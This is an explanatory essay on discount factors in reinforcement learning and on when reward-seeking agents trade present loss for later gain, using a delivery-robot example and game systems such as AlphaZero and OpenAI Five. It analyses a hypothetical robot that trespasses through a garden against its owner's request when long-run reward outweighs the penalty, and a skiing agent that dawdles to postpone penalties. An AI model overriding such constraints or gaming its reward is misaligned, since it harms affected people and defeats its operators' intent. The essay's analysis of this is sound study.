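# Discounting, long-run reward and ethical constraints

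## Rewards, discounting and the question

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, agents learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as they can. Reward is a number supplied at every step by a signal that the task's designer has set up. Most tasks run over many steps, so the agent needs a rule for adding up rewards that arrive at different times. The usual rule, called discounting, counts a reward for less the later it comes. Such an agent will accept a loss now whenever enough reward follows. The question is whether the same disposition leads it to trespass, deceive or injure when the long-run reward is large enough, and whether looking further ahead makes that more or less likely.

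### The robot and the garden

Suppose a delivery robot carries parcels back and forth between a shop and a block of flats, with another parcel always waiting at either end. The trip takes ten minutes by road and six across a private garden, whose owner has asked the robot's operator to keep it out. The first time the robot pushes through the garden's hedge, it scrapes its casing, but it leaves a gap it can use on every later trip.

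Engineers would describe this as a Markov decision process, a model made up of states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, and rewards. A state is everything about the present situation that bears on what can happen next, so here it covers where the robot is, whether it has a parcel, and whether the hedge has a gap. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and the current action, which is why the state has to include the gap. The actions are the moves open to the robot. In general, an action determines only the probabilities of the possible next states (a traffic light may hold the robot up), but this example assumes fixed travel times to keep the sums short. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each parcel it delivers, −2 for scraping through the hedge, and 0 otherwise.

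A policy is a rule that says what the agent does in each state. "Always take the road" is one policy and "always cross the garden" is another. To compare them the agent needs a single score for a whole future, and that score is the return, the sum of its rewards over time, each multiplied by its discount. In the notation of Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the return from step t onward is

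Gₜ = rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + γ³·rₜ₊₃ + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Everything after the first term is just γ times the return from the next step, so Gₜ = rₜ + γ·Gₜ₊₁. At every moment the agent is weighing what it gets now against γ times all that comes later.

Let one step be one minute and set γ at 0.99. For a single parcel, the garden route is worth 0.951 and the road 0.914, a difference far too small to outweigh the penalty of 2 for the scrape. For an endless run of parcels, the garden route is worth 16.25 and the road 9.55. The difference of 6.70 exceeds the penalty, so the best policy goes through the hedge. At γ = 0.9, the difference with endless parcels is only 0.67, so the robot stays on the road.

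The robot at γ = 0.9 keeps out of the garden only to spare its casing. The owner's wishes are not part of the reward, so this result is not evidence of good behaviour. If the hedge had had a gap from the start, the robot would cross at every discount factor strictly between 0 and 1. The textbook *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* (2022) describes a long-sighted algorithm as one that "might sacrifice early rewards in favor of larger late ones". The robot does sacrifice 2 units of reward, but the word "sacrifice" can easily hide the difference between that and what the owner loses.

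### How far ahead a discount factor reaches

At γ = 0 the agent is myopic and counts only the immediate reward. As γ approaches 1, later rewards count for nearly as much as early ones.

The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is roughly the number of future steps that matter to a discounting agent. At γ = 0.99, it is 100 steps. The same formula gives the discounted sum of a reward of 1 at every step forever. The half-life, ln(½)/ln(γ), is the number of steps after which a reward counts for half as much as an immediate one. At γ = 0.99, it is about 69 steps.

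| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Lead of the garden route over an endless future, before the scrape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 0.67 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 6.70 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 66.70 |

Neither number is a cut-off. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away still counts for 37% of its undiscounted value, and the steps beyond the effective horizon carry 37% of the total weight. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) allows a stricter limit by defining the horizon needed to cover all but a chosen fraction ε of the total weight. This gives the same 69 steps when ε is one half, and 459 steps when ε is 1%. A large enough reward can therefore influence the agent's choices from well beyond its effective horizon.

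The time horizon implied by a discount factor also depends on how long each step lasts. In Murphy's example, steps last a tenth of a second, so γ = 0.95 corresponds to about two seconds. The horizon was much longer for OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play the team video game Dota 2 at professional level. According to *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019), its training used γ = 1 − 1/6300, or about 0.99984. Each step lasted roughly 0.13 seconds, so the effective horizon was nearly 14 minutes, in games that averaged 40 minutes.

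The best policy changes abruptly at particular values of γ. *What is your discount factor?*, by Tasdighi Kalat, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi, builds on Richard Smallwood's old theorem that, for any finite Markov decision process, the values of γ from 0 up to 1 fall into finitely many intervals, with one policy optimal throughout each. In a four-state example from the paper, the best policy changes at about γ = 0.38 and again at about 0.91. For the robot with the intact hedge, it changes once, near 0.966, so seeing the robot keep to the road every time at 0.95 would give no warning of what it does at 0.97.

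### Why discount at all

One reason to discount is to keep the sum of rewards finite. Without discounting, a robot that delivers a parcel every ten minutes for ever and one that delivers every six minutes both collect infinite reward. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) note in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* that infinite values give no basis for comparison. If γ is below 1 and no single reward exceeds some maximum, the return cannot exceed that maximum divided by 1−γ.

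Discounting can also represent the chance that the process ends. Suppose the process has a probability of 1−γ of ending at each step, because the operator goes out of business or the robot's motor fails. The agent then receives a reward k steps ahead only if the process survives k steps, which has probability γᵏ. The expected undiscounted total is therefore exactly the discounted return. Dewanto and Gallagher caution that a fixed γ makes the risk of ending independent of the agent's actions. But an owner who finds wheel tracks in the flower beds may well get the robot banned from the street. The modeller would have to include that ban in the states, since γ cannot express it.

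Discounting can also reflect time preference, since people and firms often value a reward now above the same reward later. Economists treat (1−γ)/γ as an interest rate, which is about 1% per step at γ = 0.99. Multiplying by the same γ at every step is a special case. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) contrasts it with hyperbolic discounting, in which the same delay matters much less when it is far in the future. A hyperbolic discounter may prefer $1 today to $1.10 tomorrow, but also prefer $1.10 in 366 days to $1 in 365 days. When day 365 comes, it will choose the $1 instead. An agent with a constant γ never reverses its preference in this way.

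The last reason for discounting is practical, in that it makes learning more stable. Many algorithms estimate how good each state is by repeatedly sweeping over all the states, and with discounting each sweep shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. At γ = 0.99 this guarantees that the error halves within 69 sweeps, but at γ = 1 there is no such guarantee. Rewards from the distant future also add noise, and Moghimi and colleagues warn that values of γ close to 1 can make training severely unstable. In a small learning experiment by Dewanto and Gallagher, higher values of γ slowed learning, while lower values produced worse policies.

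Dewanto and Gallagher separate these reasons into discounting that belongs to the problem (a real interest rate, a real risk of breakdown) and discounting that an engineer adds to make the method work. The second kind is common, and it doesn't reflect how much anyone values the future. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, goes further, arguing that nobody has established that a fixed discount factor suits human preferences in general. He describes a walker who follows one of three paths along a cliff forever, with preferences that look sensible, and shows that no fixed γ reproduces them in a model with one state per path. But a γ that an engineer chose to keep training stable still affects what the robot does, including whether it goes through the hedge.

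### Endless futures and discounted futures

"Discounted reward over an infinite horizon" combines two ideas. An infinite horizon means that there is always a next step, and discounting means that later steps count for less. Either can occur without the other, and they have opposing effects on the robot's choices.

In a one-hour shift with no discounting (γ = 1), the robot delivers six parcels by road or ten through the garden. Subtracting two for the scrape leaves the garden route with eight, which is still more than six. The incentive to take the garden route can therefore arise without an infinite horizon or a discount factor, as long as the shift allows enough extra deliveries to outweigh the scrape. This setting is not unusual, since *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) treats discounting as optional in any task that ends.

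Discounting creates a reason to hurry in a task that ends. With one parcel to deliver, a gap already in the hedge and γ = 1, the robot is indifferent between the two routes, since the parcel earns 1 whenever it arrives. With γ = 0.99, it prefers the shorter route through the garden. In *GEM*, Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) observed this effect in a language model they trained to guess a hidden number between 1 and 50 from hints of "larger" or "smaller". Smaller values of γ led the model to finish in fewer turns, approaching the five or six needed to find the number by repeatedly halving the range. Discounting can therefore make a short cut attractive in a short task, although it is often described as a limit on long-run ambition.

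An endless future without discounting is the extreme case. Here researchers usually have the agent maximise its average reward per step, which is 1/6 for the garden and 1/10 for the road. The scrape happens only once, so it has no effect on an average over infinitely many steps, and neither would a scrape with a penalty of 2 million. An agent that maximises average reward will accept any finite one-time loss in exchange for a permanent improvement, however slight.

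An endless future could supply enough reward to outweigh the owner's wishes, but discounting limits how much of that reward counts. The thesis *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) classes the discounted setting as a finite-horizon one, "often mistakenly considered to have an infinite horizon", because a discounting agent behaves like one that expects to stop after about 1/(1−γ) steps. But discounting also shrinks any penalty for trespass. If the operator attaches a negative reward to each crossing, then at γ = 0.99 a crossing 200 minutes from now weighs only 13% as much as one made now.

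### What a constraint adds

So far the owner's request has had no standing of its own, and moral philosophers disagree about what standing it should have. In its simplest form, consequentialism holds that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Alexander and Moore (2024), in *Deontological Ethics*, describe deontology as a kind of theory about which choices morality requires, forbids or permits. Deontologists deny that good results settle the matter. Many of them believe in constraints, which McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, define as moral restrictions "that may require one not to maximize the good", other than duties that arise from special relationships. The standard example is a ban on intentionally killing an innocent person. Roman Catholic moral theology has traditionally allowed no exceptions to that ban, while other deontologists would allow a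 constraint to be broken to avert a catastrophe.

For agents that pursue reward, the definition of a constraint needs a slight extension. A constraint is a requirement not to perform a kind of act even when the act would bring about more good or more reward, and a violation is an act that breaks a constraint. "Do not cross the garden without the owner's permission" is a minor example.

The robot picks whatever scores best, but it is not a consequentialist in the philosopher's sense because its score leaves out the trampled flower beds and the owner's anger. A consequentialist would weigh these against the quicker deliveries and might well send the robot round by the road. The operator could correct this fault in the reward by adding a term for the owner's losses. A deontologist would object to crossing the garden even if the reward counted everything and still favoured that route, because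 the owner had refused permission.

The question about discounting and ethics is therefore three questions. The first is when an agent accepts a loss now for the sake of reward later, and a short formula gives the break-even point. The second is whether a constraint is only a penalty, one more negative number to weigh against the parcels. This belongs to moral philosophy, where even the claim that constraints resist such treatment is in dispute. The third is a design question, whether an agent built to maximise reward can treat a constraint as anything more than a penalty. If a constraint is only a penalty, the operator has to find the right number for the owner's refusal and add it to the reward. If it is more than that, the right number may not exist, and the operator will have to put the constraint outside the reward.

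## How much an agent will pay now for reward later

Suppose an agent can give up an amount c of reward at the present step and receive an extra r at every later step, for ever. The first extra reward arrives one step from now and counts for γr, the second counts for γ²r, and so on. These terms add up to γr/(1−γ), so the agent pays exactly when

γr/(1−γ) > c.

Multiplying both sides by 1−γ and collecting the terms in γ turns this into a condition on the discount factor:

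γ > c/(c+r).

The table shows the largest immediate loss of reward the agent will accept when r = 1. The last two columns split the endless reward stream into its first 100 steps and all later steps.

| γ | Gain of 1 at every later step | Gain stops after 100 steps | Gain starts 100 steps late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | just under 9 | 0.0002 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 63 | 36 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 95 | 904 |

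The more heavily an agent discounts future reward, the less it will give up now to gain reward later, and a myopic agent will give up nothing. Weak discounting and a long stream of gains together make an agent willing to give up more. At γ = 0.9, extending a gain of 1 per step from 100 steps to eternity adds almost nothing to what the agent will give up. If the gain stops after 100 steps, the agent will give up less than 100 at any discount factor below 1.

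When γ is close to 1, small changes in it have a large effect. Pitis points out that raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant, endless stream of reward by over 10%, and the largest immediate loss the agent will accept in exchange rises in the same proportion, from 99 to 110.

The rule also roughly predicts the delivery robot's behavior. The garden route yields one fifteenth of a parcel more per minute than the road, and the scrape carries a penalty of 2, so the rule gives a break-even discount factor of about 0.968. The true value is about 0.966, because parcels arrive whole and at intervals.

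c counts only losses in the agent's own reward, so damage to the owner's flower beds does not add to it. An operator can raise c by adding a penalty for crossing, and the same inequality then gives the penalty needed to deter a violation. If a chess program is rewarded only for winning, giving up a bishop does not add to c either, because a bishop is not itself reward.

### Gains that start late

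If the first extra reward arrives D steps later than before, every term in the sum picks up a further factor of γᴰ. The agent then pays when

γᴰ⁺¹r/(1−γ) > c.

An agent is offered 1 unit of reward per step in exchange for giving up 50 units now. At γ = 0.99, it accepts if the gain starts at once, because the stream is worth 99. It still accepts if the gain is delayed by 67 steps, which makes the stream worth 50.5, but it refuses at 68 steps, when the value falls just below 50. At γ = 0.999, it would accept a delay of up to 2,993 steps. The same delay removes a larger fraction of the stream's value when discounting is heavier.

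An agent may also have to give up reward over many steps to reach a larger one. *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Denis, 2019) describes an agent that can stay where it is for a small reward ε at every step, or walk for H steps without reward to a place that gives a reward of 1 at every step. Staying is worth ε/(1−γ) and walking is worth γᴴ/(1−γ), so the agent stays exactly when ε > γᴴ. If ε is 0.01, the reward per step is a hundred times larger at the distant place. The agent will walk 10 steps to get there if γ exceeds 0.63, but it will walk 100 steps only if γ exceeds 0.955, and 1,000 steps only if γ exceeds 0.995.

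Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation*, simulated a similar choice. At each step their agent could take a reward of 4, or move along a chain that gave nothing until the sixth step and then gave 1,000. At discount factors of 0.4 and below, the agent always took the 4 and collected 792 over 200 steps. At 0.6 and above, it always waited and collected 33,000. The agent planned by sampling possible futures instead of calculating exactly, and at 0.5 it wavered between the two choices. The researchers had given it a perfect model of the environment, so its short-sighted behaviour did not come from misunderstanding the environment.

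### What happens as γ approaches 1

For any finite loss c and any positive gain r, c/(c+r) is below 1, so there is always some discount factor at which the agent accepts the loss. If scraping through the hedge reduced the robot's reward by 2 million, the robot would still go through at any γ above about 0.99999997. At that threshold, its effective horizon would be 30 million minutes, or 57 years.

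If γ is exactly 1 in an endless task, total rewards can again be infinite and impossible to compare, and some totals do not exist. For example, with rewards of 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, the running total alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

Averaging avoids the infinities but loses sight of one-off costs, and Dewanto and Gallagher set out why in an expansion that goes back to the mathematician David Blackwell. As γ approaches 1, the return of a policy comes ever closer to

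(average reward per step)/(1−γ) + bias,

where the bias collects whatever the policy gains or loses, relative to its average, before it settles down. For the agent that pays c and then receives r for ever, the return is exactly r/(1−γ) − (c+r). The one-off cost sits in the bias, which stays fixed while the first term grows without limit, and an average-reward agent looks only at the first term.

This matters even when two policies end up equally good. Suppose the hedge also has an open gate, which the robot can use without a scrape or delay. Either way, its long-run average is one parcel every six minutes, so an average-reward agent has no reason to prefer the gate.

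The gate is better than the scrape by Blackwell's own criterion. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) defines a policy as Blackwell optimal if there is some number below 1 such that the policy is optimal for every discount factor between that number and 1. A finite Markov decision process always has such a policy, because its best policy changes at only finitely many values of γ, and the policy that is best between the last of those values and 1 meets the definition. Only the gate is Blackwell optimal here, since it beats the scrape by the full penalty for the scrape at every discount factor below 1. The criterion can also separate policies with the same total reward. In a three-state example that Dewanto and Gallagher discuss, two policies each collect a total of 2 and then nothing, and only the one that collects it sooner is Blackwell optimal.

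But Blackwell optimality does not prevent large sacrifices. Early losses affect the choice only between policies with the same long-run average reward. If going through the hedge permanently improves its reward, the Blackwell-optimal robot will do so even at a loss of 2 million, just as the average-reward robot does.

In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) study Blackwell optimality in tasks that end, where a language model earns a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and nothing otherwise. They prove that a Blackwell-optimal policy first maximises the chance of a correct answer and then, among equally accurate policies, takes the fewest steps. Heavier discounting may favour a policy that answers sooner but is wrong more often. In a small example, they compare a policy that finishes early but sometimes fails with one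 that always succeeds but needs one or two more steps. If the quick policy succeeds 90% of the time and the slow one is equally likely to need one extra step or two, the slow one is better only when γ exceeds 0.932. In training runs on mathematics problems, discounting substantially shortened the models' reasoning while accuracy matched that of the undiscounted version.

*Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) studies how close to 1 the discount factor must be for an agent to choose as it would with unlimited patience. It covers two-player games, which include ordinary Markov decision processes as a special case. With chance moves and n states, the effective horizon needed can be of the order of 2 to the power n/3, which for 90 states is about a billion steps. As of October 2026, it was not known whether any algorithm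 can find Blackwell-optimal policies in polynomial time, meaning time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. Denis adds that knowing the threshold may not be enough, because the best policy and one that is worse even by average reward can have such close values at a crucial state that a small estimation error leads to the worse one. An engineer who trains an agent with a discount factor of 0.999 therefore can't assume that it is making the choices it would make with unlimited patience.

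*Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which no γ below 1 is high enough, but the example depends on a reward that equals γ. The agent can leave a loop for a reward of −1, or go round again for a reward of γ followed by one of −1. Each lap loses 1−γ in total, so endless laps lose an unlimited amount, yet the discounting agent never leaves. If the first reward in each lap is fixed at 0.9 instead, an agent with γ = 0.9 still circles forever, but one with γ = 0.99 leaves. With fixed rewards, a high enough γ solves the problem, as Blackwell's result implies.

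### Discounting that is not exponential

A constant γ never leads to preference reversals because the relative importance of rewards in two future periods does not change as the agent approaches them (*An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, 2019).

The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that no other way of discounting by delay alone has this property. Lattimore and Hutter's *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) extends his result to agents whose discounting changes with age. An agent's preferences stay consistent exactly when, at each later time, its weights on future dates equal its starting weights on those dates multiplied by a single positive number. This is true of an agent that cares equally about every step up to a fixed date, but not of one that always cares only about the next two steps.

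Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which the second agent waits forever and collects nothing. It can stop now for a reward of 1/2, at the next step for 2/3, at the one after for 3/4, and so on. It waits because 2/3 is more than 1/2, intending to stop at the next step. At that step it waits again because 3/4 is more than 2/3, and the same happens at every later step. An agent with a constant γ of 0.9 waits twice and then takes the 3/4, because the discount on a third wait outweighs the small increase in reward. If γ were exactly 1, there would be no best time to stop, because each later step offers more.

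Hyperbolic discounting gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1+κt), where κ sets how steeply the weights fall at first. Moghimi and colleagues calculate that with κ = 1, the first step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by 1/2, whereas the tenth multiplies it by 10/11. Nine steps ahead, this agent plans to give up 2 units of reward to get 3 one step later, but when the time comes it backs out because the 3 units count for only 1.5. People reverse their preferences in a similar way. According to Gan, Hennes and colleagues (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*, laboratory subjects preferred $20 now to $50 in three weeks, but chose the $50 when both dates were three years further away.

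Lamont and colleagues observed the same thing in their simulation. With one setting of κ, their hyperbolic agent planned at each of 200 steps to take the reward of 4 once more and then set off for the reward of 1,000, but it never did.

Over an endless future, though, an agent that discounts hyperbolically will accept any finite loss now for a permanent gain, because the weights fall so slowly at long delays that their sum is infinite. This matters little in practice when κ = 1, since a gain of 1 per step would have to last more than 12,000 steps to outweigh a loss of 9, and about 10⁴³ steps to outweigh a loss of 99. Infinite sums also cause the same problem as undiscounted totals, and Lattimore and Hutter warn that an optimal policy may not exist. The usual fix is to raise 1+κt to a power slightly above 1, which makes the sum finite.

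The amount of immediate reward an agent will give up for later reward can also change with age, even while its preferences remain consistent. Lamont and colleagues tested a scheme that weights each reward by how long after the agent's start it arrives, with an effective horizon that grows as the agent gets older. For about 100 steps, the agent always took the immediate reward of 4. It then began to pursue the later reward of 1,000 occasionally, and eventually did so every time. Its early behavior was a poor guide to what it would give up later, although neither its rewards nor its rule for weighting them had changed.

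Gan and colleagues consider an agent whose discount factor γ can change over time. At each step, it applies its current γ to every future step. Suppose it must choose between a reward of 100 at step 3 and 110 at step 4. At γ = 0.95 it plans to wait, since 110 × 0.95 is 104.5. If γ drops to 0.75 a step later, the 110 is worth only 82.5, and the agent abandons its plan. Lattimore and Hutter note that an agent that foresees such a change may gain by giving up some reward now to commit itself. Gan and colleagues treat the agent at each step as a separate player in a game against its future selves, and look for a plan that none of them has reason to abandon. Such a plan always exists, but finding one can take exponential time.

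### Discounts that depend on the action

Pitis uses seven axioms to determine which forms of discounting a rational agent could have. The first four are standard conditions for maximising expected utility. The fifth makes the agent indifferent between policies that would lead to the same behaviour. The sixth requires the agent to rank future plans the same way before and after it acts, and the seventh requires that differences far enough in the future cease to matter. From these axioms he derives a value equal to an immediate reward plus a discount factor times the expected value of what follows. The discount factor may depend on the state and the action.

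Such a factor can represent a risk that the agent brings on itself. Suppose the gap in the hedge is already there, and after each delivery through the garden there is a 5% chance that the street's residents ban the robot for good. At γ = 0.99, the endless garden route was worth 16.25. With an extra factor of 0.95 on each trip, it is worth 9.01, less than the road's 9.55, so the robot takes the road.

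The factor can even exceed 1 for some actions, provided the agent still discounts in the long run. If γ is 0.9 from the time a permanent gain of 1 per step begins, the gain is worth 10 at that point. An agent will give up as much as 9 now to reach it by an action with the usual factor, or as much as 15 if the action has a factor of 1.5. Earlier theorists ruled this out by requiring every imaginable sequence of actions to have a bounded value, including one that repeats the same action forever. Pitis replies that many such sequences can't happen, and that a chess player, for example, need not assign a value to making the same opening move repeatedly.

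In *Delayed Geometric Discounts*, Jarboui and Akakzia (2022) make the more practical complaint that ordinary discounting poorly describes an agent willing to sacrifice short-term reward for the long term. One arm of their U-shaped maze holds a reward of 1 and the other a reward of 0.9. At γ = 0.99, the best policy often goes to the smaller reward because it is nearer. If we ignore a penalty for crossing one corridor, the agent will walk at most ten extra steps for the larger reward at γ = 0.99, and at most 105 at γ = 0.999. They accept that a high enough γ solves the problem in principle, but object that the value needed can be so close to 1 that training becomes unstable.

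Jarboui and Akakzia propose weights that combine several discount factors and can rise before they fall. In the simplest case, with two equal factors, the weight on a reward t steps away is (t+1)γᵗ. At γ = 0.99 this peaks about 99 steps ahead, and the most reward an agent will give up now for a permanent gain of 1 per step rises from 99 with ordinary discounting to 9,999. An agent that applied these weights afresh at every step would put off collecting a single reward forever, because the reward would always look more valuable 99 steps later. Jarboui and Akakzia avoid this when they compute the best plan by counting t from the start of the plan instead of from the current step. The plan's later stages then approach those of an agent with a constant discount factor.

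## What game-playing systems give up when they sacrifice

In the calculations so far, the agent always gave up reward. Chess players use "sacrifice" differently, to mean losing a piece on purpose for an expected attack or better position, and some of the strongest chess programs make such sacrifices. A system's willingness to give up its queen to win may or may not imply that it would also give up a person. That depends on what the program loses along with the queen, which varies considerably between games. In some games the program gives up its own reward, in others it loses nothing that its objective counts, and in others somebody else bears the loss.

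### A queen is not reward

The best-known case is AlphaZero, a system from the company DeepMind that taught itself chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, say it will give up material early in a game for gains that come much later. Material is the total value of a side's pieces, conventionally counted as 1 for a pawn, 3 for a bishop and 9 for a queen. AlphaZero still won 155 and lost only six of 1,000 games against Stockfish, the program that won the 2016 computer chess championship.

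*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero is trained. The program plays against itself and is rewarded only when the game ends, with +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and a number v, which estimates the expected result. Training adjusts the network to shrink (z − v)², where z is the actual result, and to bring the move probabilities closer to the moves that the program's search favoured. The training formula also includes a term that keeps the network's weights small, but it has no term for the number of pieces each side has.

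To choose a move, the program simulates many continuations and concentrates on those with a high expected result, v, where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Suppose it can keep a bishop, with a 30% chance of winning, 50% of drawing and 20% of losing, or give the bishop up and change those chances to 45%, 40% and 15%. The expected result is 0.10 if it keeps the bishop and 0.30 if it gives it up, so giving it up is the better move by the only measure the program has. The expected result never falls during the sacrifice, although a spectator sees a loss followed by a gain.

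Pieces are still useful to AlphaZero as a means of winning. The side with more of them usually wins, so v drops when AlphaZero loses a bishop and gets nothing in return. But the network learned from the results of games how much a bishop matters in different positions, so it could also learn the exceptions.

The version of Stockfish that AlphaZero played scored a position by adding up features that its programmers had chosen and weighted, including a point value for each piece. When it gave up a bishop, its score fell unless its search found enough compensation a few moves later. This is closer to a real sacrifice, but the points it lost were only a stand-in for reward, since the programmers counted pieces only because pieces usually help to win.

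How a designer scores results also affects which sacrifices a program will make. Silver and colleagues note that AlphaGo Zero, the Go program from which they developed AlphaZero, maximised its probability of winning, whereas AlphaZero maximises the expected result, including draws. For example, a chess program might have to choose between a certain draw and a queen sacrifice that wins 30% of the time and loses 70% of the time. If a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the sacrifice has an expected result of −0.4, so AlphaZero would take the draw. A program that looked equally far ahead but maximised only its probability of winning would sacrifice the queen, because a draw gives it no chance of winning.

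### Move 37, and why board games need no discounting

AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's stones on the fourth. Players were conventionally taught not to do this because it lets the opponent secure territory along the side. According to DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, the move had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used. An account published by Google Arts & Culture explains that this was AlphaGo's own estimate of how likely a player was to choose the move, so it doesn't measure how likely the move was to work.

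AlphaGo used one network to propose moves and another, the value network, to predict the winner. The margin of victory did not count, so AlphaGo would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by 20 points. Any territory it conceded with move 37 was therefore like AlphaZero's bishop, useful for winning but not part of the objective. AlphaGo lost no stones with the move, but it departed from a convention among human players, and its objective did not reward following conventions.

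We can learn little about discounting from either case. The usual reason for a discount factor is to keep the total reward finite, and a game of chess or Go ends with a single reward, so its total is already finite. DeepMind's later system MuZero played both board games and Atari video games. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) explains that MuZero trained on the final result in board games, and that the method allows for discounting because some tasks, such as Atari games, have long episodes with rewards along the way.

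Discounting would distort play in a board game by giving the program the same reason to hurry as the delivery robot with a single parcel. At γ = 0.99 per move, a win 20 moves away counts for 0.82 and a win 60 moves away for 0.55. The program would pass up a certain win in 60 moves for a line that wins in 20 moves 70% of the time and otherwise draws, since 0.7 × 0.82 is about 0.57. In a lost position it would prolong the game, because a defeat 60 moves away counts for only −0.55. AlphaZero can make sacrifices for a distant win because it doesn't discount, and the reward that justifies them comes at the end of a finite game rather than from an endless future.

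### Gold and towers in Dota 2

In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Each player controls a hero, who can earn gold by killing computer-controlled creatures, which players call farming. The designers of OpenAI Five rewarded it for events during the game as well as for the result. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lists the rewards. Winning was worth 5 to every hero on the team, and destroying one of the enemy's outer defensive towers was worth 2.25. A hero also received 0.006 for each unit of gold it gained, and −1 for dying. OpenAI Five was therefore rewarded directly for gold, whereas AlphaZero gets no reward for keeping a bishop. When OpenAI Five's heroes stopped farming and gathered to attack a tower, they gave up the reward for the gold they would have earned.

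How much gold a hero should give up depends on the discount factor, γ. OpenAI (2018) reported raising γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 during one training run, which lengthened the half-life of a reward from 46 seconds to five minutes. By the end of the project, γ was about 0.99984, with a half-life of nearly ten minutes. The table applies each value of γ to an outer tower that will fall in three minutes. Without discounting, the tower would be worth 375 gold to each hero.

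| γ | Half-life | Gold worth giving up now for a tower in three minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.998 | 46 seconds | 25 |
| 0.9997 | 5 minutes | 250 |
| 0.99984 | 10 minutes | 300 |

These figures use the final system's reward weights and leave out several adjustments, such as a factor that gradually reduced every reward except the one for winning over the course of a match. Even so, the first increase in γ multiplies the acceptable loss by ten, and the next raises it by only a fifth, because most of the tower's value already counts by then.

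The system's play was consistent with this. OpenAI observed that it gave up gold in the short term for map control, and that it repeatedly abandoned the lane where its heroes could farm most safely so it could take over the enemy's. Professional teams had adopted the same tactic only a few years earlier. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* also describes the high discount factor as shifting weight from farming and kills to towers and victory. But these are observations of one system, and a player can abandon a lane for many reasons.

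*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* also reports a direct test of the horizon. The researchers took a skilled agent trained with an effective horizon of three minutes and continued its training with several different horizons. Agents with longer horizons won more often against the original agent, up to the longest horizons tried (between six and twelve minutes), though the gains shrank as the horizon grew. Since the starting agent and the rewards were the same, the longer horizon probably caused the improvement. The test didn't measure how much gold the agents gave up, so it supports the claim about sacrifice only indirectly.

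A second training run suggests that the last extension of the horizon was unnecessary. OpenAI trained a new agent, Rerun, whose horizon never exceeded six minutes, compared with 14 minutes for the final version of OpenAI Five. Rerun won over 98% of its games against that version. It had other advantages, since its designers kept the game and the network fixed throughout training, but the shorter horizon didn't prevent it from playing better.

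The researchers also tried a version that received reward only for winning or losing, with a horizon of about an hour. It learned more slowly but eventually beat a hand-written program consistently. For this version, gold was only a means to winning, like AlphaZero's bishop. A hero that stopped farming gold to attack a tower would give up reward in the main version but not in this one, although the decision would look the same on screen.

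### Putting off a penalty

In the Atari game Skiing, looking further ahead makes an agent more careful not to break a rule. The skier has to reach the bottom of a slope as fast as possible and pass through gates, each marked by a pair of flags, on the way. The agent loses a little reward at each step, and each missed gate adds five seconds to the final time. The game applies all the penalties for missed gates together at the finish.

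*Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* (2021) points out what a low discount factor does here. An agent that has missed some gates can reduce the weight of the penalty by taking longer to finish, so it dawdles. The break-even point is easy to work out. Let each step cost 1, let P be the penalty waiting at the finish, and let the finish be n steps away. With H for the effective horizon, the agent's return is

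−H + γⁿ(H − P).

If P is smaller than H, the bracket is positive and the agent does best to finish at once. If P is larger, the bracket is negative and each step of delay increases the return, so the agent would never finish.

Atari games run at 60 frames a second and the agent acts on every fourth frame, so the five-second penalty for missing a gate equals 75 steps. At γ = 0.99, where H is 100, two missed gates are enough to make dawdling worthwhile. At γ = 1 − 1/500, it takes seven missed gates. The researchers settled on roughly 1 − 1/5000, which would require 67, more than the whole course contains. Their agent averaged −3,697, compared with −4,337 for an average human player. An older algorithm that differed only in the formula for its training errors scored −29,751, so a long horizon was not enough by itself.

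More general systems don't have γ chosen by hand to suit a single game. *Agent57* (2020) presents the first agent to exceed the human benchmark on all 57 Atari games in a standard set. The agent adjusts its own discount factor during training, and it scored −4,203 on Skiing.

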